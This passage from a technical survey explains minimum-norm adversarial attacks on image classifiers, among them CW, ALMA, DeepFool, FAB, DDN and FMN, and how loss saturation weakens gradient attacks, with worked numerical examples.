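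To compare loss functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so attacking one image with one target label requires 400,000 passes. Targeting all nine wrong labels in a ten-class problem takes 3.6 million passes per image.

Later evaluations have used smaller searches. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) ran CW with nine values of c and up to 10,000 steps for each, which took about 156,000 queries per CIFAR-10 image. With up to 1,000 steps, it took about 16,000 queries and the median ℓ2 distance stayed at 0.40, so the extra steps did not reduce the median distance on these models. Even a reduced search is slow on large networks, taking more than 35 hours for 1,000 ImageNet photographs in the 2018 paper by Rony and colleagues. CW can also fail despite the search, as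 it does on nearly all images for at least one robustly trained MNIST model.

### ALMA: a weight that follows the constraint

A binary search over the weight uses only whether each run succeeded. An attack can instead check after every step whether the model misclassifies the input and adjust the weight immediately, so it needs only one run.

The Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks (ALMA), by Rony and colleagues, does this with a method from general constrained optimisation. It first makes the misclassification constraint independent of the scale of the logits by dividing the margin loss by the gap between the highest and the third-highest logit:

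d = L(x + δ, y) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

If the true class has a logit of 10 and the next two classes have 7 and 5, d is 3/5 = 0.6. Multiplying all logits by ten doesn't change d. As with the margin loss, d is negative exactly when the model misclassifies the input.

ALMA minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty P(d) with two parameters, the multiplier μ and the penalty parameter ρ:

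- P(d) = μd + μρd² + ρ²d³/6 if d ≥ 0
- P(d) = μd / (1 − ρd) if d < 0

The slope of this curve at the boundary is μ, so μ has the role of the penalty weight there. The slope is steeper for a correctly classified image and flatter for a misclassified one. At every step, ALMA computes the slope P′(d) at the current point and moves μ part of the way towards it:

μ ← α·μ + (1 − α)·P′(d)

The weight μ grows while the model is right (d > 0) and shrinks while it is wrong (d < 0). For example, suppose μ = ρ = 1 and α = 0.9. At d = 0.6, the slope is 1 + 1.2 + 0.18 = 2.38, so μ rises to about 1.14. At d = −0.6, the slope is 1/1.6² ≈ 0.39, so μ falls to about 0.94.

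The second parameter, ρ, is for inputs on which this isn't enough. Every ten steps, ALMA checks whether it has found any adversarial example. If it hasn't, and d has fallen by less than 5% since the last check, it multiplies ρ by 1.2, which makes μ grow faster.

The textbook version of the method nearly finishes minimising the sum for each μ before changing it. Rony and colleagues found this too slow for attacks, so they update μ and the perturbation together. But without averaging (α = 0), μ jumps to high values and the perturbation grows with it. On one MNIST image, averaging with α = 0.9 reduced the final ℓ2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71.

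ALMA still needs some tuning. It chooses its first step size for each input so that the first step produces a perturbation of size ε, which the user sets for each distance measure and which is not a perturbation budget. Setting ε to about a tenth of the expected final distance works well, so the user needs a rough estimate of that distance. The averaging constant α is 0.5 for runs of 100 steps and 0.9 for runs of 1,000. Rony and colleagues kept all other settings the same for every model and dataset.

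A run of 1,000 steps uses 2,000 queries, and on CIFAR-10 it gave a median ℓ2 distance of 0.38, slightly below CW's. Short runs can give much larger distances. For ℓ1 on ImageNet, the median was 19.8 after 100 steps and 12.1 after 1,000, so one still has to check whether more steps would reduce the distance further.

### PDGD and PDPGD: the weight as a second player

Matyasko and Chau treat the perturbation and the weight as two players in a game. In their primal-dual gradient descent attack (PDGD), the first player changes δ to minimise

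λ1·‖δ‖ + λ2·log(1 + e^{L(x + δ, y)})

The second player sets the weights λ1 and λ2, which are positive and add up to 1. Their ratio λ2/λ1 corresponds to c. The logarithm is a smooth loss that falls as the margin loss falls. The second player doesn't use this loss and considers only whether the model actually misclassifies the input.

Each step of PDGD updates both players:

1. Move δ against the gradient of the weighted sum, using Adam, and clip the image to the valid range.
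2. Raise λ2 if the model still classifies the image correctly, or lower it if the model errs. The update adds to the logarithms of the weights, which multiplies the weights themselves, and then rescales them to add up to 1.
3. Store the perturbation if it causes an error and is no larger than the best one so far.

The objective that Matyasko and Chau give for the second player has zero gradient once the model misclassifies the input, so an implementation needs an extra rule to lower λ2. Multiplicative updates suit a weight whose right value varies by orders of magnitude. A weight that grows by 10% per step covers the 65,000-fold range seen on MNIST in about 117 steps.

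PDGD needs the gradient of the norm, which doesn't work for ℓ0 and works slowly for ℓ1. The proximal version, PDPGD, leaves the norm out of the gradient. It takes a step of size t on the loss alone and then applies a proximal operator, which finds the best compromise between staying near the new point and having a small norm:

δ ← prox(δ − t · gradient of the loss)

For the common norms, this operator is a simple formula whose strength depends on t and on λ1/λ2:

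- For ℓ1, it moves every change towards zero by a fixed amount. With an amount of 0.05, the changes (0.30, −0.08, 0.02) become (0.25, −0.03, 0).
- For ℓ0, it sets changes below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest alone. With a threshold of 0.05, the same changes become (0.30, −0.08, 0). For colour images, it can treat the three values of a pixel as a group.
- For ℓ2, it shortens the whole perturbation without changing its direction.
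- For ℓ∞, it cuts the largest changes down to a common level. With a strength of 0.05, (0.50, 0.49, 0.10) becomes (0.47, 0.47, 0.10), which avoids the oscillation that CW had to work around.

In theory, the proximal step also converges faster on convex problems. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps, compared with 1/√T for ordinary descent on a norm with corners. Neural networks aren't convex, so this is a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee faster convergence.

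Both attacks still need a step size for δ. Matyasko and Chau chose it from 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for each model and dataset, and kept the initial weight and its rate of change at 0.1 throughout. They also set the range of random starting points for each dataset. One run of 500 steps takes about 1,000 queries, but they used up to 100 restarts and then refined the best result for another 500 steps. The total is up to about 101,000 queries, which is in the range of a CW search.

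### σ-zero: counting changed values

Because the ℓ0 norm has no useful gradient, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count of changed values with a smooth function:

Σ δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.01 counts as 0.09, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.5 as 0.996. The attack sums these counts, divides the sum by the number of input values d, and adds the result to the margin loss, which is cut off at zero. While the model classifies the input correctly, the gradient comes mostly from the margin loss. Once the model misclassifies it, the margin loss is zero and the attack only reduces the sum. The attack therefore doesn't need to search for c.

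The smooth count has a weakness. Its slope vanishes at zero, so it leaves many tiny changes in place, and each of them counts fully in the true ℓ0 norm. σ-zero removes them with a threshold τ. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and divide it by its largest entry, so that the largest becomes 1 or −1.
2. Take a step of size η, which starts at 1 and decreases over the run, and clip the image to the valid range.
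3. Set every change smaller than τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
4. Raise τ by 0.01·η if the model errs, to remove more changes, or lower it by the same amount if the model is right.

In the first step, then, only values whose gradient is at least 30% of the largest can survive.

Cinà and colleagues removed parts of the attack to test what each contributes. On one CIFAR-10 model, the full attack changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 input values. The median rose to 3,070 without the threshold and to 65 without dividing the gradient. Fixing the threshold at 0.3 instead of adapting it left the median at 32. Adapting the threshold mattered much more without dividing the gradient, as the median was 505 with a fixed threshold and 65 with an adaptive one.

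The attack needs little tuning. Cinà and colleagues used the same settings for all 18 models in their study, and when they varied σ between 10^−7 and 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 model, the median number of changed values stayed between 12 and 14. With 1,000 steps, or 2,000 queries, σ-zero found an adversarial example for every image on the two MNIST models, four CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models in their main comparison. The medians were 9 and 16 on the MNIST models, 11 to 32 on CIFAR-10 and 3 to 23 on ImageNet. These figures count each colour value separately, so they aren't comparable with counts of whole pixels.

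On all ten models, these medians were lower than those of every other minimum-norm attack in the comparison. The next-best attack must start from an image that the model already misclassifies, and on one ImageNet model it took 205 seconds per image, compared with 2.8 for σ-zero. But σ-zero doesn't always find the smallest perturbation. On one CIFAR-10 model with a budget of 50 changed values, a fixed-budget attack called Sparse-PGD caused errors on 84.6% of the images, and σ-zero did so on 82.7%.

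## Attacks that follow the decision boundary or adjust the radius

An attack needs a penalty weight only if it adds perturbation size and error into one sum. DeepFool, FAB and the Brendel and Bethge attack avoid this sum by approximating the decision boundary near the current point as linear and using a formula to find the nearest point on it. DDN and FMN take steps much like PGD's, but change the radius of the permitted ball during the run.

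### DeepFool

DeepFool starts from the clean image and repeats three operations:

1. For every wrong class, compute the distance to a linear approximation of its boundary, which is the logit gap divided by the dual norm of the gap's gradient.
2. Move to the nearest of these linear boundaries by the shortest route.
3. Stop if the model now errs. Otherwise, start again from the new point.

With two classes, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. It follows the tangent down to zero, computes a new tangent there, and repeats. Newton's method can approach the boundary without ever crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. They found that fewer than three iterations were usually enough. On a laptop, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds for an MNIST image, while L-BFGS took more than four seconds. But each iteration needs a gradient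 for every class, so it takes ten backward passes for MNIST and a thousand for ImageNet unless the attack is limited to the most likely classes. There is little to tune besides the factor of 1.02 and a limit on the number of iterations.

DeepFool is fast partly because it stops at the first error it finds, and that point need not be the nearest one. For example, suppose an input has two coordinates, starts at the origin and has no pixel limits. There is one rival class, and the margin loss is the larger of two linear functions, which a network with ReLUs can compute:

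L = max(6 − 3·x1, 5 − x1 + x2)

| Point | Margin loss | Gradient | DeepFool's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 6 | (−3, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (2, 0) | 3 | (−1, 1) | (1.5, −1.5) |
| (3.5, −1.5) | 0 | (−1, 1) | none, boundary reached |

DeepFool ends at a distance of 3.81 from the origin, or 3.88 after the multiplication by 1.02. The nearest boundary point is (2.5, −2.5), at a distance of 3.54. Each move took the shortest path from the current point to the linear boundary, but the second move started from (2, 0), not from the origin. The first move had carried the point partly parallel to the boundary it eventually reached, and no later step removes that part of the movement. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

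The excess is only 10% here, but it can be much larger in a real network. In the 2018 paper that introduced DDN, Rony and colleagues ran DeepFool on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network. It found an adversarial example for 99.3% of the images, but the median ℓ2 distance was 0.42, compared with 0.13 for the Carlini and Wagner attack (CW). At a budget of 0.5, robust accuracy was 38.3% under DeepFool and 0.2% under CW. On an ImageNet network, though, DeepFool's median of 0.27 was lower than CW's 0.40, so an attack can badly overestimate the robustness of one model and still be adequate for another.

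### FAB: a pull back towards the original

Croce and Hein argue that DeepFool gives poor results because nothing in it keeps the search near the original image. Their Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) keeps the linear approximation but biases each step towards the original.

FAB first chooses the nearest linear boundary in the same way as DeepFool. It then computes two points on this boundary, the one nearest to the current point and the one nearest to the original image, and moves to a mixture of them:

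next point = (1 − α) · (projection of the current point) + α · (projection of the original)

Both projections lie on the linear boundary, so the mixture does too. The weight α depends on the distances of the two points from the boundary:

α = min( d_current / (d_current + d_original), α_max )

The linear approximation uses the gradient at the current point, so it is reliable only near that point. When this point is close to the boundary, α is small and the attack stays in the region where the approximation holds. The cap α_max, for example 0.1, prevents a large jump towards the original when the current point is far from the boundary.

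DeepFool computes each move without the pixel limits and clips the pixels afterwards, so clipping can leave the image short of the linear boundary. FAB finds the nearest image on that boundary that is within the limits. If there is none, FAB changes every relevant pixel as far as the limits allow in the direction that brings the image closer to the boundary.

A slight overshoot then helps the attack cross the real decision boundary. Whenever the model misclassifies the current point, FAB saves that point if it is the closest to the original input so far, moves 10% of the way back to the input, and continues from there, whereas DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point.

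The example above shows how this removes the sideways part. FAB's first move also ends at (2, 0). In the second, the current point projects to (3.5, −1.5) and the original to (2.5, −2.5). With α capped at 0.1, the mixture is (3.4, −1.6). If we leave out the overshoot and count this boundary point as an error, going back 10% gives (3.06, −1.44), where the model is correct again. The next boundary point is (3.24, −1.76). Each later round leaves about 82% of the sideways displacement, and the tenth boundary point is at a distance of 3.54, within 0.2% of the minimum.

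Croce and Hein tested both additions on an adversarially trained MNIST network in ℓ∞. Mixing the projections with α_max = 0.1 gave lower robust accuracy than DeepFool, even without the step back towards the original. The attack did worse with that step alone than with both additions, for the same number of restarts. So the gain doesn't come merely from running DeepFool for longer.

After the last iteration, FAB refines its best adversarial example with a sort of binary search along the straight line back to the original, using the logits to choose where to divide the interval. For example, if the rival class's logit leads by 1 at the adversarial example and trails by 3 at the original, and the gap changes linearly, the boundary is a quarter of the way back to the original. FAB checks the model at the estimated point, replaces one end of the line with that point, and repeats, for three steps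 in all.

FAB has no step size, because the distance to the linear boundary determines how far it moves. Croce and Hein prove that multiplying all logits by the same positive factor doesn't change the attack's output, just as it doesn't change the distance to a linear classifier's boundary. In contrast, the gradient of cross-entropy at a correctly classified image vanishes as the scale of the logits grows, which can stop PGD. FAB avoids this form of gradient masking, but it would still fail if the gradients of the logits were zero or pointed in useless directions.

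Croce and Hein count two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration of FAB. Pintor and colleagues point out that FAB is slow on problems with many classes because it needs gradients for every output class. A targeted version considers one wrong class at a time and keeps the best result over several runs. The user can still set α_max, the overshoot, the step back, the number of iterations and the number of restarts, but Croce and Hein report that the same values work well across datasets, architectures and norms.

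### The Brendel and Bethge attack

DeepFool and FAB normally approach the decision boundary from the clean image. The attack introduced in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019), usually called the Brendel and Bethge attack (BB), instead starts from an input that the model already misclassifies, which may be nothing like the clean image. In the paper's experiments, this starting point was the nearest image in the dataset, by ℓ2 distance, that the model assigned to a different class. A binary search of at most ten steps along the line from the starting point to the clean image then finds a point near the boundary.

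From there, BB moves along the boundary towards the clean image. Write x for the clean image, z for the current point and s for the next step. Each iteration solves

minimise ‖z + s − x‖_p

subject to

- L(z) + ∇L(z)·s = 0
- ‖s‖₂² ≤ r
- z + s ∈ [0, 1]^d

The objective is the distance from the clean image after the step. The first constraint puts the new point on the linear approximation of the boundary. If the previous step left the point slightly off the real boundary, this constraint also corrects the error. The second constraint limits the length of the step to a neighbourhood called a trust region, because the approximation is accurate only nearby. The last constraint keeps the image valid.

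The trust region always uses the ℓ2 norm, while the distance to the clean image can use ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. Brendel and colleagues use differences between log-probabilities for the error condition. These equal the differences between logits, so L is the same margin loss as before.

In the earlier example of a linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and margin 10, an attack that has reached the boundary at (−3.33, 0) is 2.67 units along the boundary from the smallest perturbation, (−1.2, −1.6). With r = 1, BB covers this distance in three steps, and the size of the perturbation shrinks from 3.33 to 2.60, 2.11 and 2.00. A large enough r would cover it in one step here, but when the boundary is curved, a long step can end far from it. A very small r keeps the approximation accurate but slows progress.

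BB needs no penalty weight or perturbation budget, so the only parameter Brendel and colleagues list, apart from the number of steps and the starting point, is the trust-region radius. They expect gradients to be most informative near the boundary, where BB spends nearly the whole run. An attack that starts at the clean image may have to cross a region where the gradients are nearly zero before it gets near the boundary.

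They compared BB with other attacks on six models, using 1,000 images and tuning every attack, with up to 96 settings for CW. BB's advantage varied widely between models. On an adversarially trained MNIST model by Mądry and colleagues, its median ℓ2 distance was 1.15, compared with 1.59 for DDN and 3.24 for CW. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, the medians were 0.72, 0.73 and 0.75, respectively. In ℓ∞, a normally trained ImageNet network had 37.0% robust accuracy under BB and 51.0% under PGD at the same budget, while the CIFAR-10 model had 57.0% under BB and 57.1% under PGD. BB can find much smaller perturbations on some models, but on others the choice among these tuned attacks hardly matters. The result can also depend on the starting point.

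Each step takes one forward and one backward pass and solves the constrained problem. General-purpose solvers are too slow and numerically unstable for images, so Brendel and colleagues derived a specialized algorithm for each norm. They say these algorithms add little to the running time, but later measurements by Pintor and colleagues show that this depends on the norm (see the comparison below).

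### DDN: direction and size in turn

An attack can also avoid approximating the decision boundary by running PGD in a ball around the original image and adjusting the ball's radius after every step. The radius shrinks if the model misclassifies the perturbed image and grows if it doesn't, so it should approach the size of the smallest perturbation that the attack can find.

Rony and colleagues' Decoupled Direction and Norm attack (DDN) does this in ℓ2. It starts from the clean image with a radius ε of 1, and each step works as follows:

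1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy and rescale it to length α.
2. Add it to the current perturbation, which changes the perturbation's direction.
3. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the model misclassified the current image, or by 1 + γ if it didn't.
4. Rescale the new perturbation to length exactly ε.
5. Clip the pixels to the valid range and, if desired, round them to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file.

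The attack returns the smallest perturbation that caused an error at any step. The gradient affects only the direction of the perturbation, and the radius rule sets its size, so the attack needs no weight to balance the two.

A trained model often gives the true class a probability very close to 1, so the cross-entropy loss and its gradient are tiny at the clean image and can grow by several orders of magnitude during the attack. A step proportional to the gradient would be far too short at first or far too long later. DDN therefore rescales the gradient so that each step has a length the user chooses, which falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run.

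The value of γ depends on the number of steps. The smallest change that an image file can store is one brightness level in one pixel, or 1/255. Since DDN rounds the pixels, the radius must be able to fall below 1.5/255, or about 0.006. With γ = 0.05, a radius of 1 falls to about 0.006 after 100 successive reductions. If the smallest perturbation has size 5, the radius needs 33 successive increases to grow from 1 to 5, which is a third of a 100-step run.

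DDN nearly matched or beat CW with much less computation. On a normally trained MNIST network, 100 steps of DDN gave a mean distance of 1.46, 4% above the 1.40 that CW reached with an average of about 54,000 gradients per image. On CIFAR-10, the mean distance was 0.150 for DDN and 0.154 for CW. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 steps of DDN took about ten minutes and gave a lower mean distance than CW did in more than 35 hours, although DDN failed on 0.4% of the images. These results are all for ℓ2, and the method does not carry over easily to other norms.

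### FMN line by line

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) by Pintor and colleagues extends this idea to ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. It usually starts from the clean image, with δ = 0 and a radius of ε = 0, and has not yet stored an adversarial example. It then repeats these operations for K steps:

1. Compute the margin loss L at the current point and its gradient g.
2. Set the radius rate γ for this step.
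3. If the model is correct and the attack has not yet found an adversarial example, set ε = ‖δ‖_p + L/‖g‖_q.
4. If the model is correct but the attack has found an adversarial example before, multiply ε by 1 + γ.
5. If the model errs, store δ if it is the smallest so far. Then multiply ε by 1 − γ, or set it to the size of the stored perturbation if that is smaller.
6. Set the step size α for this step.
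7. Move against the gradient: δ ← δ − α·g/‖g‖₂.
8. Project δ onto the ball of radius ε.
9. Clip the pixels to the valid range.

Finally, the attack returns the stored perturbation. For a targeted attack, the loss is the logit gap that CW uses, and everything else stays the same.

Line 3 applies the distance formula for a linear classifier. In a network, the estimate can be too small or too large. In the DeepFool example, it gives 6/3 = 2 at the origin, although the nearest error is 3.54 away. At (2, 0), the estimate becomes 2 + 3/√2 ≈ 4.12, because the formula adds the distance already covered to the distance remaining, as if both lay in the same direction. The sum is larger than necessary, but it ensures that the ball includes the nearest point on the current linear boundary. The attack can then reach the boundary quickly and shrink the ball later.

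Once the attack has found an adversarial example, the best radius is probably close to the current one, so lines 4 and 5 change the radius ε by a small percentage. Line 5 reduces it further when the perturbation lies well inside the ball. For example, if the radius is 1, γ is 0.1 and the model errs with a perturbation of size 0.8, the next radius is 0.8 rather than 0.9.

Line 7 rescales the gradient to ℓ2 length 1 whatever norm the attack minimises, so only the step size α determines how far δ moves. A step of ℓ2 length 1 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by only about 0.018. A step can therefore be long in ℓ2 and short in ℓ∞. Pintor and colleagues start with α between 10 and 1,000 for ℓ∞, and between 1 and 10 for the other norms.

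The projection in line 8 is the only operation that needs a separate procedure for each norm. This table applies it to the perturbation (0.5, 0.3, −0.1):

| Norm | Projection | Radius | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | cut every change to at most ε | 0.25 | (0.25, 0.25, −0.1) |
| ℓ2 | shorten the whole perturbation to length ε | 0.3 | (0.25, 0.15, −0.05) |
| ℓ1 | move all changes towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero, until they sum to ε | 0.6 | (0.4, 0.2, 0) |
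| ℓ0 | keep the ε largest changes and set the rest to zero | 2 | (0.5, 0.3, 0) |

The projection leaves a perturbation unchanged if it is already inside the ball. This is the main difference from DDN, which always rescales to length ε and so lengthens short perturbations too. Pintor and colleagues say that constant rescaling hinders the search for a good direction in other norms, especially ℓ0 and ℓ1. Rescaling a perturbation doesn't change its ℓ0 size.

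FMN differs from DDN in four other ways. It uses the margin loss instead of cross-entropy because the margin loss saturates less. It estimates the first radius instead of asking the user for one. It reduces γ over the run, while DDN keeps it constant. It can also start from a misclassified input, which it first brings closer to the boundary with a ten-step binary search.

### Why γ has to decay

Suppose the smallest adversarial perturbation has size 0.85, γ stays at 0.1, and the attack has just found an adversarial example at a radius of 1. To isolate the effect of the radius rule, assume that the perturbation's size always equals the radius and that the model misclassifies the input whenever the radius is at least 0.85.

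| Step | Radius | Does the model err? | Smallest success so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | yes | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.81 | no | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.891 | yes | 0.891 |
| 5 | 0.802 | no | 0.891 |
| 6 | 0.882 | yes | 0.882 |

The radius never settles, however long the attack runs, but keeps jumping back and forth across 0.85 by about a tenth at a time. A reduction followed by an increase multiplies it by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, so the smallest successful radius improves by only 1% every two steps. It reaches 0.856 at step 12. At step 14 the radius is 0.847, which is just too small, so it rises to 0.932 and the slow decrease starts again.

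DDN has the same slow drift, with the radius shrinking by a factor of 1 − γ² = 0.9975 every two steps for γ = 0.05. Rony and colleagues count this as an advantage because it makes the search finer than γ alone would suggest. The drift does make the search for the smallest successful radius finer, but the radius still changes by 5% at every step, including the last. In a real network, the attack also has to improve the direction of its perturbation, and such large changes in radius give it less chance to do so near the boundary.

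FMN therefore reduces γ along a cosine curve:

γ_k = γ_K + ½·(γ_0 − γ_K)·(1 + cos(πk/K))

The rate falls from about γ_0 to γ_K, which Pintor and colleagues set to 0.0001. With γ_0 = 0.1, it is about 0.085 after a quarter of the run, 0.05 halfway and 0.015 after three quarters. The radius therefore swings less over time, and near the end it can change only slightly at each step. The step size α follows the same kind of curve, so both the size and the direction of the perturbation settle.

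This has a drawback in short runs. With 20 steps and γ_0 = 0.1, the radius only falls to about 35% of its starting value even if every step reduces it. If the first adversarial example is four times too large, such a run can't reach the smallest perturbation through the radius rule alone. A larger γ_0, such as 0.3, would make this possible but would also make the early swings wider.

### What the steps cost

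Pintor and colleagues timed four of these attacks on the CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues. They count only forward passes as queries, so each time below covers one forward pass and the other work that goes with it. The attacks could cause any wrong label.

| Attack | Main work besides the network passes | ms per query, ℓ2 | ms per query, ℓ∞ | Main settings left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
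| FAB | two projections onto a linear boundary | 84.3 | 84.6 | α_max, overshoot, step back |
| BB | constrained minimisation | 26.6 | 61.3 | trust-region radius, starting point |
| DDN | rescaling to the radius | 24.1 | not defined | first radius, γ, step size |
| FMN | radius update and projection | 24.9 | 24.8 | first and last values of γ and the step size |

BB's extra optimization problem adds little time in ℓ2, as Brendel and colleagues said, but it more than doubles the time in ℓ∞. In targeted ℓ0 attacks, BB took 99.7 milliseconds per query and FMN took 26.1. FAB is slow in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ because it computes gradients for all ten classes. Each FAB step also includes two forward passes, so a whole step takes about twice the time shown.

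Using less computation per step doesn't help an attack that needs many more steps, and BB or FAB may make more progress per step because they use the shape of the boundary. FMN and DDN are easier to implement, however, because they need only a gradient and a simple projection, which any PGD implementation already has.

### From a fixed budget to a minimum norm

A good fixed-budget attack can also find small perturbations by running a separate binary search over ε for each image. Locating a distance between 0 and 1 to within 0.001 takes ten runs. At 100 steps per run, that makes 2,000 queries, the same as 1,000 steps of FMN. Each run normally starts afresh, without using the adversarial example found at the previous budget.

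A single failed run can also make the search overestimate the distance. Suppose the smallest perturbation has size 0.3, but the attack fails to find an adversarial example at ε = 0.5. The search then uses 0.5 as a lower bound and tries only larger budgets, so it can't return a value below 0.5. A minimum-norm attack also increases the radius after a failure, but it can shrink it again a few steps later.

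One can instead draw a robustness curve by running the attack on all images at a fixed set of budgets. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks that includes FAB, at ten budgets per model and joined the resulting robust accuracies with straight lines. This gives an approximate curve, but it only narrows each image's distance to the interval between two budgets. It also takes a lot of computation, because a single budget could require as many as 7,566 queries.

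Their own alternative, APGDmin, changes the radius within a single run. It takes Auto-PGD (APGD), a fixed-budget attack that adjusts its own step size, and adds a radius rule similar to FMN's:

- The first radius comes from the same linear estimate of the distance to the boundary.
- After an error, the radius shrinks towards the size of the best perturbation found so far. Otherwise it grows. The rate of change decays along a cosine curve.
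- The step size changes in proportion to the radius. If the radius falls from 0.10 to 0.09, a step of 0.020 becomes 0.018, so it still covers the same fraction of the ball.
- At certain checkpoints, the attack halves the step size and continues from the best adversarial example so far.

Pintor and colleagues suggested in 2021 that FMN might benefit from improvements to PGD, such as momentum and restarts. APGDmin also combines these ideas, but it starts with an improved PGD and adds FMN's changing radius.

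For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, these are the only changes to APGD. The ℓ1 version also keeps a projection that accounts for both the ball and the pixel limits at once. FMN projects onto the ball first and clips afterwards, which can leave part of the radius unused. For example, suppose two pixels have original values 0.9 and 0.5, the proposed perturbation is (0.5, 0.3) and the ℓ1 radius is 0.4. Projecting onto the ball gives (0.3, 0.1). The first pixel can rise by only 0.1, so clipping leaves (0.1, 0.1), which uses half the radius. The exact projection is (0.1, 0.3), which uses all of it.

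APGDmin seems to be most useful in ℓ1. Scionis and colleagues used an algorithm to divide 12,000 queries per image among several minimum-norm attacks so that the combined result came as close as possible to the attack frontier, the smallest perturbation that any attack in their pool finds for each input. In ℓ1, the algorithm gave 9,000 queries to APGDmin, including its restarts, and 300 to FMN. In ℓ2, APGDmin received 2,900 queries, fewer than PDGD and fewer than the total for ALMA and its targeted runs. The algorithm gives more queries to attacks that succeed where the others fail, so these shares don't show how well APGDmin would do alone, or how it would compare with a binary search around the original APGD.

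## Tuning the loss, the step size and the number of steps

A well-designed attack can still return distances that are far too large if its settings don't suit the model. The gradient of the loss can vanish, the steps can be too short to make progress or too long for the attack to converge, and the run can end too early. Researchers have tried to avoid these failures with fixed rules, formulas and, for FMN, an automatic search for the best settings.

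### How cross-entropy loses its gradient

Multiplying all logits by 10 changes no prediction, so it leaves the true distance of every image unchanged. It can still stop an attack that uses cross-entropy. Take a model with two classes, where z_y is the logit of the true class, z_r the logit of the rival and p_y the probability of the true class. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is

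∇CE = (1 − p_y) · ∇(z_r − z_y)

If the true class leads by 2, p_y is 0.88 and the factor in front is 0.12. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the lead to 20 and reduces the factor to about 2·10⁻⁹. The gradients of the logits also become ten times longer, but that hardly makes up for the smaller factor.

In exact arithmetic, a tiny gradient would do no harm to PGD in ℓ∞, which uses only its sign. With two classes, the cross-entropy even gives the same direction as the margin loss. But computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about 6·10⁻⁸ away from it, so the computer rounds a p_y of 0.999999998 to exactly 1. A program usually computes the gradient as the sum of two terms:

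−(1 − p_y)·∇z_y + p_r·∇z_r

The first term is now zero, but the second is not, because the format can store 2·10⁻⁹. The attack therefore still pushes the rival's logit up but no longer pushes the true class's logit down. If the lead grows to roughly 90 or 100, p_r also becomes too small to store, and the whole gradient is zero.

Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, call rounding and underflow a fundamental reason why gradient attacks misjudge robustness. They point out that underflow alone does not fully explain the problem, since many images have a smaller lead than underflow requires.

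Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 defence with this problem. When they ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, so the attack achieved almost nothing. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack much stronger.

### Losses that don't saturate

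The margin loss avoids this problem because it has no exponentials. Croce and Hein proposed another alternative, the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which is the scaled margin d from ALMA with the sign reversed. The table compares the three losses for an image with a logit of 10 for the true class and logits of 7 and 5 for the next two classes.

| Loss | Formula | Logits 10, 7, 5 | Logits 100, 70, 50 |
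|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y | 0.055 | 9·10⁻¹⁴ |
| Margin loss | z_y − highest other logit | 3 | 30 |
| DLR | −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest − third-highest logit) | −0.6 | −0.6 |

An attack raises the cross-entropy and the DLR loss, and lowers the margin loss. Multiplying the logits by ten makes the gradient of the margin loss ten times longer without changing its direction, so this affects only attacks that use the gradient's length. Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask this gradient too.

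The DLR loss has its own weakness, because an attack can raise it by increasing the denominator without bringing the image closer to an error. In the example, raising the second class's logit from 7 to 8 raises the loss from −0.6 to −0.4 and cuts the true class's lead from 3 to 2. Lowering the third class's logit from 5 to 2.5 raises the loss by the same amount but leaves the lead at 3. The loss also needs at least three classes. For a targeted run, Croce and Hein replace the third-highest logit in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest, because otherwise the loss would be stuck at −1 whenever the target was the third-highest class.

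On 43 models trained for robustness in ℓ∞, average robust accuracy under APGD was 54.0% with the cross-entropy loss, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with DLR. On individual models, the margin loss did up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. The choice of loss made little difference for models trained for robustness in ℓ2.

Cross-entropy can also be kept if the logits are rescaled. Yu and Xu divide the logits by Δ, the gap between the two highest, and multiply them by a constant T before computing the loss. The attack treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. In a two-class model, the true class then always leads by T. With T = 1, the value they chose, the factor in front of the gradient is 0.27 however large the original logits were.

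*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives T by finding the value that makes the main term of the gradient as large as possible, so that a rounding error of a given size distorts it least. For two classes this means maximising T/(1 + e^T), which gives T ≈ 1.28. The maximum is only about 4% higher than the value at T = 1, so at least in this simple case nearly all of the benefit comes from dividing by Δ. The paper reports that its version of the loss beats cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR and the original T = 1 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This version sets the scale of the loss automatically, but the user still has to choose the step size and the number of steps.

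### Steps that are too short or too long

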